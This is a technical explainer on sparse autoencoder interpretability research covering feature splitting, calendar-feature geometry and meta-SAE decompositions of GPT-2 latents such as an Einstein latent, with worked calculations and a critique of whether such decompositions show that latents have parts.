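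Bussmann and Leask retrained the decoder on 100 million tokens, because latents that count as novel can still overlap enough to make the reconstruction overshoot. Suppose two latents from different SAEs have decoder directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and an activation vector of length 10 points exactly along one of them. That latent's SAE reconstructs the vector with a strength of 10. The other SAE has no closer direction, so its best reconstruction uses its latent with a strength of 6. Both latents pass the 0.7 rule, so the stitched dictionary includes both, and its reconstruction measures 13.6 along the true direction instead of 10. Each added SAE size can contribute another partial copy. Retraining leaves the encoders alone, so every latent is active on the same inputs and with the same strength as before, but it adjusts the decoder directions so that the contributions add up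 properly.

Most directions moved little during retraining. Bussmann and Leask also checked two latents that had moved further, to cosine similarities of 0.73 and 0.74 with their originals, and found that the interpretations had hardly changed. This supports the view that the latents remain as interpretable as they were. However, some of the improvement in MSE may come from retraining rather than from combining sizes. L1 training makes strengths too small, and a retrained decoder could partly correct for that by lengthening its directions, if the procedure allowed it. An ordinary SAE might also gain from such retraining.

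### Three patterns of links

The simplest pattern is one-to-one, where both SAEs have learned the same latent, as with the two latents for the word "with". In a one-to-many group, called feature splitting, one latent in the smaller SAE is linked to several in the larger one. In a many-to-one group, one latent in the larger SAE is linked to several in the smaller one. A group can also mix these patterns, as the made-up example does.

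In the first doubling, 879 latents of the larger SAE have at least one link. The smaller SAE has only 768 latents, so some groups must gain members. If all 768 have a link, each is replaced by an average of only 1.14 latents in the larger SAE, so the splitting is mild.

Decoder similarity can miss a split altogether, though. Suppose a broad latent's direction is the mean of $n$ narrower ones, and every pair of these has cosine similarity $c$. Each narrow latent then has a cosine similarity to the broad one of

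$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,c}{n}}$$

Two perpendicular latents each score 0.71, just above the threshold. Seven perpendicular latents each score 0.38, so all seven would count as novel. For a seven-way split to be detected, the narrow latents would need a cosine similarity of more than 0.4 to each other. Comparing sizes one doubling at a time reduces this problem, because a latent can split less at each step.

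Splitting also has two possible explanations. The small-SAE latent might represent a general concept that the model really has, or it might be a merger, because a dictionary with too few latents can lower its error by combining features that tend to occur together. If it is a merger, the larger dictionary is separating features that should not have been combined. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, discusses this kind of merging under the name hedging.

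### Days of the week

A commenter on the forum post asked whether split latents are exclusive, so that an input activates only one of them, or act as coordinates in a shared subspace, so that inputs commonly activate a mixture. The second case would resemble the way red, green and blue combine to make other colours. The commenter proposed days of the week as a test, because earlier work had found that language models arrange them in a ring in a two-dimensional plane. The commenter predicted that one weekday latent would split first into three latents that span the plane and then into seven exclusive ones.

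*Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, a follow-up post on the same SAEs, partly confirms this. The 768-latent SAE has one weekday latent, which is strongly active on all seven days and lies near the mean of the single-day latents. Of the ten weekday latents in the largest SAE, seven respond to one day each and three respond to every day, so broad latents remain alongside the narrow ones. The counts do not show the predicted stage of three latents. Months behave much like days, but most latents for calendar years respond to a range of years or to a pattern such as the start and end of decades. Only the largest SAEs have more than a few latents for single years.

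That post classified a latent as single-day from its 20 strongest activations, so weaker activations might still overlap. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often each pair of latents was active on the same token and compared this with the rate expected if the latents were independent. Most latents in the GPT-2 SAEs were close to independent, but a small fraction formed clusters that were active together more often than chance. Co-occurrence became less frequent and the clusters smaller as the dictionary grew.

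One cluster, from layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, contains eight latents for days of the week. Seven respond only to their own day, so they are mutually exclusive, but they lie in a shared subspace and their activations form a ring in calendar order. The eighth is active together with the correct day latent whenever the token lacks a leading space, although it looks like a second Tuesday latent when examined alone. For example, "Monday" at the start of a line activates two latents, while " Monday" in mid-sentence activates one.

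Latents in other families can be active together. In Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues found a latent for "some of" and another for "all of". Both are active on "most of", and their relative strength varies with the quantity, from "many of" to "almost all of". In a sparser SAE for the same layer (L0 of 22 instead of about 80), a similar cluster separated the phrases more cleanly. Whether latents are mutually exclusive may therefore depend on the sparsity setting as well as on the concept.

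Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, made this dependence explicit. They distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent a curved shape such as a ring:

- *Capture*: a small fixed group of latents spans the shape's subspace and is active together across the whole shape.
- *Shattering*: each latent covers its own patch, and different latents are rarely active together.
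- *Dilution*: many partly redundant latents overlap, and no compact group accounts for the shape.

On synthetic data with known shapes, TopK SAEs went from shattering to capture to dilution as the number of active latents increased. On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained five types of SAE with L0 between 64 and 256. Individual latents were selective for particular days, but reconstructing a shape well took many more latents than the shape has dimensions. They classify this as dilution, which falls between the commenter's two possibilities.

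Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations gradually from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. The positions between days therefore have a meaningful effect on later layers. Seven exclusive latents describe which day a token names, but they do not show that the model stores the days as seven separate items.

### Why splitting may have no natural end

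A ring gives an SAE reason to keep splitting. If only one latent can be active, it takes 32 latents to reconstruct every point on a circle to within 10% of its radius, and 63 to get within 5%. If two can be active, three directions spaced 120 degrees apart reconstruct every point exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. For a feature that fills part of a $d$-dimensional subspace, with length $t$, at most $k < d$ active latents and an allowed error of $\varepsilon$, the number of latents needed is at least

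$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The number grows without limit as the allowed error shrinks.

They also show that extra directions lower the L1 loss even when the SAE could reconstruct the feature perfectly without them. A point midway between two perpendicular directions has an L1 penalty of about $1.41t$ if both latents represent it, but only $t$ if it has its own latent. The proof assumes an idealised feature spread evenly over a sphere and does not apply to TopK. Days of the week occupy only seven main positions, so an SAE gains less from an eighth or ninth direction. In Mistral 7B, though, Dalili and Mahdavi identified 77 SAE latents that respond to month names, and the 12 that contribute most account for only 28% of the set's activation.

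Some splits have no evident meaning. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that mention two people. The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs split it into ten or more latents. Each latent is active on a small, mostly separate set of examples with nothing obvious in common. These latents are alternatives in the commenter's sense, but a person could not say what distinguishes them. The researchers reproduced the effect on toy data drawn from two round clusters, where an SAE with enough latents reached a lower loss than the ideal SAE, which has one latent per cluster.

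The training loss can therefore reward splitting even when there are no finer features to find. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* suggests testing whether split latents have distinct causal roles in the model, and reports finding no study that shows they do in the GPT-2 case it discusses. Splitting is also weak evidence that the model lacks general concepts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so a larger SAE would split "base64" into digits and letters even if the model also represented the broader category.

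### Large latents with several small relatives

Leask and colleagues found that some narrow latents in larger dictionaries have several parents, and they took this many-to-one pattern as a sign of compound latents. Feature splitting does not predict the pattern, because if larger dictionaries only divided broad latents into narrower ones, each narrow latent should have one parent.

They illustrate the idea with coloured shapes. A small SAE could represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of them active for each coloured shape. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for every combination, with only one active at a time. Its "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square" in the smaller SAE. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary because fewer latents are active for each input. Its latents would look more specific, but they would contain no information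 that the six lacked.

The links are only a rough guide to how common compound latents are, because they would miss many of them. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular, a blend can have a cosine similarity above 0.7 to both only if it is almost exactly even. A blend with twice as much blue as square has similarities of 0.89 and 0.45, so it looks like an ordinary narrower version of "blue". An even blend of three perpendicular directions has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so it looks novel.

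The opposite mistake, taking a related latent for a compound, is also possible. If two latents of the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of 0.6, a direction midway between them has a similarity of 0.89 to each. A latent with that direction might be a compound of the two or a third member of a family of related concepts. Leask and colleagues allow for both when they call such latents an "interpolation or composition" of the smaller SAE's latents. Decoder similarity can also fail to identify families. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to group latents for colours, days and temperature, it did not separate the three, but measures based on which latents are active together did.

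## Atomicity: breaking latents into parts with a meta-autoencoder

Many compound latents do not show up in links between dictionaries, so Leask and colleagues tested atomicity more directly with the meta-SAE. It reconstructs each latent's decoder direction from a small set of shared directions. If a few of these are enough to reconstruct a latent's direction, and each has its own meaning, the latent looks like a compound.

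Bart, Michael and Patrick, three members of the same team, first published the method in a 2024 forum post, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*. They point out that researchers sometimes assume that monosemantic latents are atomic, and that "atom" is even the term for a dictionary entry in dictionary learning.

They also had reason to expect compound latents before running any experiments. A model that reads a mention of Albert Einstein probably also represents that he was German, famous and a scientist. Those properties come with every mention, so the sparsest solution is for one Einstein latent to add all of them at once.

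### How a meta-SAE works

A meta-SAE has the same design as an ordinary SAE, but its training data are the decoder directions of an SAE that has already finished training. No text is involved at this stage. The meta-SAE approximates each direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ as

$$\mathbf{d}_i \approx \mathbf{c}' + \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_{ij}\,\mathbf{m}_j$$

Here $M$ is the number of meta-latents, $\mathbf{m}_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$, $a_{ij}$ is its nonnegative weight in latent $i$, and $\mathbf{c}'$ is a bias vector.

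Leask and colleagues trained their meta-SAE on the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, using each latent as one training example. The meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents and uses BatchTopK with an average of 4 active meta-latents per latent, so one latent can have a single part and another can have six.

The meta-SAE was trained on only 49,152 directions, while the original SAE was trained on 300 million tokens. In the paper, the meta-SAE made 2,000 passes over these directions in batches of 4,096. The forum post gives a shorter schedule of 2,000 batches of 16,384, or about 667 passes. The difference probably matters little, since the post and the paper list the same six parts for the Einstein latent. But the weights quoted below come from the post, and the overall measure of fit comes from the paper.

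The meta-SAE has to be much smaller than the SAE it decomposes. If it had 49,152 meta-latents, one for each latent in the GPT-2 SAE, it could reconstruct every latent's direction by copying it, without decomposing any of them. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026), which trains an SAE and a meta-SAE together to discourage compound latents, explains that a small meta-dictionary cannot memorise individual directions and has to find ones that many latents share. The GPT-2 SAE has about 21 latents for every meta-latent. With 4 meta-latents active per latent, the average meta-latent contributes to about 85 latents.

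Substituting the decomposition into the original SAE's formula shows what it means for an activation vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\left(\mathbf{c}' + \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,\mathbf{m}_j + \mathbf{r}_i\right)$$

The vector $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the part of latent $i$'s direction that the meta-SAE does not reconstruct. If the Einstein latent is active with strength 10 and has a weight of 0.31 on a "science" meta-latent, it adds the science direction with strength 3.1. The new description has simpler parts but more of them. About 42 latents are active on a typical input, so with four meta-latents each, the description could need up to about 170 terms, and it would still leave out the errors $\mathbf{r}_i$.

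The weights $a_{ij}$ are the same for every input and the meta-SAE never uses the original encoder, so the meta-SAE decomposes what a latent adds to the reconstruction but not the rule for when the latent is active. For example, the Einstein latent can contain a "German" direction without being active on a sentence about Berlin.

### How much the meta-latents explain

The meta-SAE approximates each of the 49,152 decoder directions as a combination of about four directions from a shared set. These approximations explain 55.47% of the variance among the decoder directions, where always predicting the average direction would score 0% and perfect reconstruction would score 100%.

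A rough calculation shows that this is far more than chance would give. Random directions in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so if both the latents and the meta-latents were random, the best four of 2,304 meta-latents would explain only about 5% of a latent's direction. Training would raise that figure somewhat even on random data, but not close to 55%, so the latents of the large SAE must share a good deal of structure.

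The result also holds for Gemma 2 2B. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained meta-SAEs on dictionaries for that model, again with an average of 4 active meta-latents. The meta-SAE for their largest ordinary dictionary (36,864 latents) explained 55% of the variance. The match with the GPT-2 figure is a coincidence, because these meta-SAEs were much larger relative to their dictionaries, with one meta-latent for every four latents instead of one for every 21.

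The trend across dictionary sizes is more informative. In ordinary dictionaries, the explained share rose with size, as expected if larger dictionaries contain more compounds. The meta-SAEs also grew, which makes reconstruction easier, but this probably doesn't explain the whole rise. The share stayed roughly constant for Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to keep broad latents as the dictionary grows, and was 42% at their largest size. Bussmann and colleagues treat the explained share as a proxy for how much information the latents have in common.

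### Einstein in six parts

The best-known example is a latent that responds to references to Albert Einstein. Bart and colleagues list six active meta-latents:

| Meta-latent | Weight | Weight squared |
|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | 0.096 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | 0.040 |
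| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | 0.036 |
| Total | | 0.369 |

All six meta-latents fit "Einstein", with five describing the man and the last describing how his name is spelled. Each also covers many other things, so none is smaller than "Einstein" in the everyday sense. Bart and colleagues therefore point out that meta-latents may not be intrinsically more basic than latents, and that "Einstein" may be the better unit for some purposes.

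The squared weights show roughly how much of the latent the six parts cover. Suppose that the latent's direction and the six meta-latent directions all have length one, that the six are perpendicular to each other, and that the bias is negligible. The squared weights sum to 0.369, so by Pythagoras' theorem the parts account for about 37% of the latent's squared length. The reconstructed direction would then have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{0.369} \approx 0.61$ to the original. This is below the stitching rule's threshold of 0.7, so the sum of the six parts would not count as a match for the Einstein latent.

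Real meta-latents need not be perpendicular. "Science" and "astronomical terms", for instance, could easily overlap. The squared length of the sum is

$$\Big\|\sum_j a_j\,\mathbf{m}_j\Big\|^2 = \sum_j a_j^2 + 2\sum_{j<k} a_j a_k\,(\mathbf{m}_j\cdot\mathbf{m}_k)$$

If the six directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.1 to each other, the total would rise from 0.37 to about 0.55. If the weights are the best-fitting ones, the parts would then explain 55% of the latent, which is about the average for the whole dictionary. The 37% estimate therefore assumes that the parts are perpendicular, but they probably leave much of the latent unexplained either way.

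Bart and colleagues acknowledge the remainder, writing that "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents". They leave open whether it is something unique to Einstein or a mixture of further parts. Some of it is probably physics, because the parts cover electricity and energy but not relativity or quantum mechanics, Einstein's main fields. Those topics are rarer in text and may not have meta-latents of their own.

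A comparison with Thomas Edison also suggests that the meta-SAE may leave out much of what makes Einstein a particular person. Edison was also famous and associated with science and electricity, and his name starts with E too. The directions of the SAE's Edison and Einstein latents have a cosine similarity of 0.47. Nationality distinguishes the two men, and astronomy does to some extent.

### Rugby, Android and less tidy cases

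Two other examples from the post also appear in the paper:

- A latent for rugby has five parts: sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R, and terms for activities or processes.
- A latent for the Android operating system has three parts: mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The last is presumably there because Google, which develops Android, is based in California.

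Bart and colleagues describe their examples as "slightly cherry-picked", and one that the paper leaves out is harder to interpret. A latent for phrases about democratic principles and social equality decomposes into meta-latents described as regulation and policy, cultural identity and politics, themes of personal development, and conjunctions of phrases related to emotions. The first two are plausible parts of the concept, but the other two look more like associations or poor descriptions of the meta-latents.

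The post also includes two latents chosen at random, which are a better guide to the typical case. One responds to "parted" in phrases such as "parted ways". Its meta-latents concern ending or stopping, words related to "part" or "portion", crossings and boundaries, collaborations, and adverbial phrases such as "iron out". Together they describe the phrase surprisingly well, covering the literal word, the relationship that ends and the path implied by "ways". The other latent responds to descriptions such as "sheet of" and "wall of". Three of its five meta-latents concern phrases with "of": one for collections, one for quantities and one for such phrases in general. A fourth concerns physical descriptions, and the fifth, "user prompts with 'to'", has no obvious connection. The post gives the same five weights for both latents, probably because of a copying error, so the weights are little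 help in judging how well either decomposition fits.

Some meta-latents have no clear meaning. The most frequent one is active on 2% of the SAE's latents, or nearly 1,000, which is more than ten times the average. Bart and colleagues suggest it might be an average direction for whatever the other meta-latents explain badly. If so, it is a correction term that helps the reconstruction, and a decomposition that includes it has fewer meaningful parts than active meta-latents.

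### Identifying a latent from its parts

To check interpretability beyond a few examples, Leask and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini read text on which an SAE latent was active to varying degrees and wrote a description of the latent.
2. For each meta-latent, it read the descriptions of all the SAE latents that contain it, with examples of the text that activates them most, and described what they had in common.
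3. It then read only the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one SAE latent, and chose which of five SAE latent descriptions they matched best. One was correct and the other four belonged to random latents.

On a random sample of 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The sampling error is about three percentage points. If the model guessed at random whenever the meta-latent descriptions didn't help, the descriptions were enough to identify the latent in about two thirds of cases. The failures may be due to bad decompositions or to bad descriptions at either of the first two steps.

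This is good evidence that most decompositions are related to the latent's meaning. But the test is easy, because with four random alternatives, a single hint about sport is normally enough to find the rugby latent, whatever the other four meta-latents are. A harder version would ask the model to pick the Einstein latent from among latents for Edison, Newton and other scientists, and would show whether the parts describe the latent or just its general topic.

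The procedure also leaks a little information, because GPT-4o-mini wrote each meta-latent's description from a group of latents that included the one it later had to identify. The average group has about 85 members, so this probably matters only for the rarest meta-latents.

The test also does not distinguish a latent's parts from concepts that are merely related to it. Descriptions of the latents for Edison, "astronomer" and "physics" would probably also lead a model to Einstein, although Edison is not a part of Einstein. And because the test uses only descriptions, it cannot show whether the language model itself uses the parts separately. Bart and colleagues examined that question in a small experiment on editing facts about cities.

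### Meta-latents compared with an ordinary small dictionary

A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents is about the same size as a small SAE trained directly on activations. If both have learned much the same directions, the large SAE's latents are built from things that a small SAE had already found. Bart and colleagues compare the meta-latents for Einstein with the nearest latents in two dictionaries, leaving out the Einstein latent itself. The numbers are cosine similarities to that latent:

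| 3,072-latent SAE | | 49,152-latent SAE | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, maths or physics | 0.39 | "Physics" | 0.50 |
| Science and scientists | 0.39 | Famous scientists and philosophers | 0.49 |
| Prominent figures | 0.37 | "Astronomer" | 0.47 |
| Germany or Germans | 0.31 | Edison | 0.47 |
| Astronomical terms | 0.30 | Famous writers and philosophers | 0.45 |
| Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations | 0.29 | "Scientist" | 0.43 |

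The small dictionary's latents resemble the meta-latents, with science, prominence, Germany and astronomy appearing in both lists. The large dictionary's latents have higher similarities but often represent concepts related to Einstein rather than properties of him. Matching latents and meta-latents can also differ in scope. The small dictionary's astronomy latent is active mostly on the Moon, the Earth, planets and asteroids, while the corresponding meta-latent also covers galaxies, black holes, astronauts and *Star Wars*.

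No latent in the 3,072-latent SAE has a similarity above 0.39 to the Einstein latent, so the 0.7 rule would class it as novel, even though the smaller SAE has directions for several of its parts. This may be a real case of the rule handling a blend of several directions badly, although the rest of the latent could still be new information.

The similarity holds for the dictionaries as a whole. Many meta-latents have no close match (cosine above 0.7) in the 49,152-latent SAE they came from, but often have one in the 3,072-latent SAE. Meta-latents are also closer to perpendicular to each other than the large SAE's latents are. Bart and colleagues attribute this to dictionary size rather than to meta-latents being more basic, because the latents of the 3,072-latent SAE are about as close to perpendicular.

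Leask and colleagues also replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the meta-SAE's encoder for 5,000 epochs. They used random directions as a baseline. The retrained meta-SAE reconstructed the large SAE's latents only slightly worse than the original meta-latents did. They take this small difference as confirmation that latents in larger SAEs are composed of latents from smaller ones.

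However, the replacements came from four small SAEs with between 768 and 6,144 latents each. Together these offer 11,520 directions, or five for every meta-latent, which made good matches easier to find. The result shows that the four SAEs collectively contain good substitutes for the meta-latents, but not that any one of them would do equally well.

Meta-latents match the latents of the 3,072-latent SAE less closely when compared by which latents they link. Bart and colleagues drew two graphs of the 49,152 latents. One graph links two latents if they share a meta-latent. The other links two latents if both have a cosine similarity above a threshold to the same latent of the 3,072-latent SAE. They set the threshold so that both graphs had the same number of links, and only 28.92% of the links were the same.

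This overlap is well above chance. The average latent has four meta-latents, and no meta-latent is active on more than 2% of latents, so at most about 8% of all pairs can share one. Two unrelated graphs of that density would have about 8% of their links in common. But 71% of links differ, which Bart and colleagues take as a sign that the meta-SAE uncovers substantially different relationships.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the links are defined, because a single similarity threshold can leave some latents with several possible links and others with none. The "sheet of" latent has similarities of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.50 to its three nearest latents in the small SAE, while the highest similarity is 0.39 for Einstein and 0.33 for "parted". With a threshold of 0.45, for example, "sheet of" could be linked to others through three small-SAE latents, but Einstein and "parted" could not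 be linked to anything. The meta-SAE gives each of these latents five or six parts. The graphs could therefore differ a lot even if the meta-latents and the small SAE's latents had identical directions. A fairer comparison would use sparse regression to decompose each large-SAE latent into a few small-SAE latents, then check which latents share a part.

A commenter on the post also gave a reason to expect real differences between meta-SAEs and ordinary SAEs. An ordinary SAE learns from tokens, so common concepts influence its training more than rare ones, whereas a meta-SAE gives every decoder direction equal weight, however seldom the latent is active. A meta-SAE should therefore be coarser than an ordinary SAE for common concepts and finer for rare ones, as long as the rare ones have latents at all. A member of the team found this plausible and added that meta-SAEs should also favour features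 that split a lot, since these help reconstruct many latents.

Bart and colleagues do not claim that meta-latents are the true atoms of the model's computation. They say they would not be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width. They also expect that sparse regression on a small SAE's latents would give similar decompositions, so a researcher who already has a small SAE may not need a meta-SAE. Their argument against atomicity requires only that an interpretable decomposition exists, by whatever method it is found.

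### One meta-SAE for eight dictionaries

Bart and colleagues trained a second meta-SAE on the decoder directions of all eight GPT-2 dictionaries, 195,840 in total, three quarters of them from the two largest SAEs. Because the dictionaries share the same meta-latents, the parts of a broad latent can be compared directly with the parts of the narrower latents it splits into.

Their example is the word "talk". In the 24,576-latent SAE, one latent responds to it, and this latent has a single active meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the 49,152-latent SAE it splits into several. The post mentions seven but lists six, all of which keep the "talking" meta-latent:

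| Latent in the 49,152-latent SAE | Additional meta-latents |
|---|---|
| "Talk" | None |
| "Talk" as a noun | Verbs used as nouns; conversation, discussion or interview |
| "Talk" as the first word of a sentence | Verbs in the imperative |
| "Talk" in phrases such as "let's talk about" | "Let's" or "I want to"; regarding a topic |
| "Talking" as an adjective, as in "talking point" | Verbs used as adjectives; profane language |
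| "Talking" or "chatting" | Conversation, discussion or interview |

The additions make sense, except for the profane language, and they give feature splitting a simple form in which each narrow latent is the broad one plus whatever distinguishes its use. Cosine similarities would show that the six latents are related to "talk", but not how they differ from each other.

But the pattern is partly a product of the training set. Bart and colleagues found that latents from smaller SAEs have fewer active meta-latents on average, which they suspect is largely because similar directions recur across dictionary sizes. If several dictionaries have nearly the same "talk" direction, it appears several times in the meta-SAE's training set, so giving it its own meta-latent lowers the training loss more. A narrow variant that exists only in the largest dictionaries appears just once or twice. The fact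 that the broad "talk" latent has only one part is therefore weak evidence that "talk" is a basic unit of the model.

Repetition explains the additional meta-latents less well. "Verbs used as nouns" and "verbs in the imperative" are not specific to talking, and including them helps a meta-SAE mainly if the same directions also help reconstruct latents for other verbs. These meta-latents suggest that the large SAE represents a grammatical distinction similarly across many words, while its dictionary has a separate latent for each combination of word and grammatical role.

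## Does a sparse decomposition show that a latent has parts?

Some researchers treat the question as settled. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, presents it as a fact that SAE features are not atomic and that meta-SAEs can decompose them. Levinson penalises an SAE during training when a meta-SAE can easily reconstruct its directions, which makes sense only if easy reconstruction is a sign of blended concepts. But anyone can write a vector as a sum of other vectors in endless ways, so a decomposition alone proves nothing about parts. The argument needs four premises:

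1. A weighted sum of a few meta-latent directions approximates the latent's decoder direction.
2. Each of those meta-latents has a meaning that a person can state.
3. The meta-latents are simpler than the latent.
4. The language model uses them separately.

If all four premises hold, the latent is not atomic. Leask and colleagues base their conclusion on the approximation and its interpretability, and their main text includes no causal test. The five-way matching test, in which GPT-4o-mini identified 73% of latents from descriptions of their meta-latents, gives fair support for interpretability. The other premises are harder to defend.

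### The unexplained half

Four meta-latents per latent, on average, leave about 45% of the variance among decoder directions unexplained, and Bart and colleagues accept that the Einstein latent is more than the sum of its meta-latents. This would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to replace the latent with its meta-latents. It matters less for whether the latent is atomic, because a latent with one real part and an unexplained remainder still has two components.

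It is harder to tell whether the explained portion is a real part, because the meta-SAE could return the same weights and the same remainder in two different cases. In the first, GPT-2 has separate directions for Einstein himself, for Germany and for science, and the SAE has merged them because they occur together. Bart and colleagues lean towards this account, describing the Einstein latent as a combination of properties that often co-occur, together with the presence of the "Einstein" token. In the second, GPT-2 has a single direction for Einstein that lies close to its directions for Germany and science, because this helps later layers treat related things alike.

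A researcher might learn what the remainder contains by adding only that unexplained vector to GPT-2's activations. If the model then began to favour words such as "relativity", the remainder would contain information specific to Einstein. If nothing recognisable happened, it would more likely be error or a mixture of minor parts.

### Would an ideal dictionary also decompose?

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the forum post, doubted that the method could distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one. Steiner suggested that a small meta-SAE might work even on an idealised SAE, with some loss, if it could discard rare events or properties without adding much error. One of the post's authors replied that an idealised SAE "just has no structure relating features", so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find. The author was not sure that such an SAE is possible, or even desirable.

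A rough calculation for a dictionary without such structure supports the reply. If all the latents had unrelated directions, the meta-SAE could copy 2,304 of them exactly (4.7% of the dictionary) and explain about 5% of each of the others by chance, or roughly 10% in total instead of 55%. Ignoring rare latents would also increase the meta-SAE's error as much as ignoring common ones, because its training gives every latent the same weight.

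However, the reply uses "idealised" to mean, in part, lacking structure. Indivisible units can still resemble each other. If GPT-2 had indivisible features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" with similar directions, a meta-SAE would find structure even in a dictionary that listed them perfectly. The 55% figure is therefore strong evidence that the latents are related, but weaker evidence that they have parts. This disagreement shows the need for something else Steiner asked for, a mathematical account of the properties that latents and meta-latents should have.

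The controls leave this gap open. Bart and colleagues compared the learned meta-latent directions with random ones, which tests whether the learned directions capture anything about the dictionary. It does not test what a meta-SAE does to latents that have no parts. For that, a researcher would need four steps:

1. Generate artificial activations from a known list of indivisible features, some of which have similar directions.
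2. Train an SAE and confirm that it recovers the list.
3. Train a meta-SAE on the recovered directions.
4. Check how much variance the meta-latents explain and whether they look meaningful.

Neither the post nor the main text of the paper reports a test on a dictionary known to be atomic. If a meta-SAE still explained half the variance of such a dictionary with plausible-looking meta-latents, the GPT-2 result would be little evidence about whether latents are atomic. The coloured shapes would be a useful companion test, because a meta-SAE with six meta-latents should split each of the nine combination latents into one of three colours and one of three shapes.

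Clustering is another missing comparison. stefanhex, in *stefanhex's shortform*, asks whether ordinary SAEs explain so much of a model's activations because the activations really are sums of sparse features, or only because they fall into clusters. The same question applies to decoder directions, since feature splitting produces families of similar latents. If the GPT-2 SAE, with its 21 or so latents for every meta-latent, consisted of families of 21 in which each pair had a cosine similarity of 0.3, the average direction of a family would explain

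$$\frac{1 + 20 \times 0.3}{21} = \frac{1}{3}$$

of each member. One meta-latent per latent could therefore explain a third of the variance by identifying families, without any latent being a combination of anything. The true similarities may be lower, but a clustering baseline would show how much of the 55% needs a sum of several directions.

### Similarity without parthood

Similar concepts, such as Edison and Einstein, can have similar directions even if neither is part of the other. Curved shapes provide a more general version of this point. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, notes that straight lines are not the universal "atoms" of a network's representations, although SAE features can still reveal more complex geometry.

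Days of the week show how this could mislead a meta-SAE. Imagine seven latents whose directions are evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order, with Monday at 0 degrees. A meta-SAE with three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, can reconstruct all seven perfectly with at most two active at a time. For example, Tuesday lies at about 51 degrees, so its direction is

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{Tue}} \approx 1.07\,\mathbf{m}_{0} + 0.90\,\mathbf{m}_{120}$$

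The meta-latent at 0 degrees is active on every day from Saturday to Wednesday, and the one at 120 degrees is active on every day from Tuesday to Friday. A language model could describe both and use the descriptions to identify Tuesday. But "Saturday to Wednesday" is a coordinate that helps locate Tuesday among the other days, not a part of Tuesday in the way that being German is one of Einstein's properties. The decomposition is exact, sparse and interpretable, but it does not show whether Tuesday is atomic.

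The GPT-2 results fit this picture only partly. Einstein's meta-latents link him to scientists, Germans and words starting with E. These groups have little to do with each other, so no single curve or family would link them. In a comment reproduced on the forum page *All of Joseph Bloom's Comments + Replies*, a member of the meta-SAE team reports many meta-latents related to spelling or sound. Similar meaning is unlikely to explain why a latent for a scientist would share a direction with "elephant", so spelling is good evidence that the latent includes at least one separate kind of information. Similarity remains a good alternative explanation for meta-latents that are closer in meaning, such as sports activities and sports leagues in the rugby latent.

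The similarities a meta-SAE finds also depend on its training data, in which rare and common latents count equally. The commenter who raised this point suggested choosing decoder directions in proportion to their average activation across the text, but was unsure whether the result would be more fundamental. If the two versions produced different meta-latents for the Einstein latent, at least one set would reflect the choice of weighting more than the latent's own composition, though this would not show that latents lack parts.

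The headline figure also depends on weighting all latents equally. Suppose a tenth of the latents accounted for half of all activity, and the meta-SAE explained 30% of each of those and 58% of each of the others. The average over latents would be 55%, but weighted by activity it would be 44%. The published figure therefore describes a typical dictionary entry, which may differ from a typical contribution to GPT-2's activations.

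### Simpler or only coarser

Because meta-latents resemble the latents of a small SAE, Leask and colleagues conclude that the large SAE's latents are compositions of the small one's. Under the 2023 conjecture, a small dictionary's latents may instead be rough summaries of the finer features in a large one. A "science" latent might then summarize the features for Einstein, Newton and others without being a component of any of them.

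Sparse reconstruction cannot decide between these accounts, because it works in both directions. Take four latents for scientists and suppose that each direction is an equal blend of a shared "science" direction $\mathbf{s}$ and something unique:

$$\mathbf{e}_i = \frac{\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{u}_i}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ and all the $\mathbf{u}_i$ are orthogonal unit vectors. "Science" explains half of each scientist's squared length, but the best weighted sum of the four scientists explains four fifths of "science", because their unique portions partly average out. By explained variance alone, "science" looks more like a composition of scientists than the scientists look like compositions that include science.

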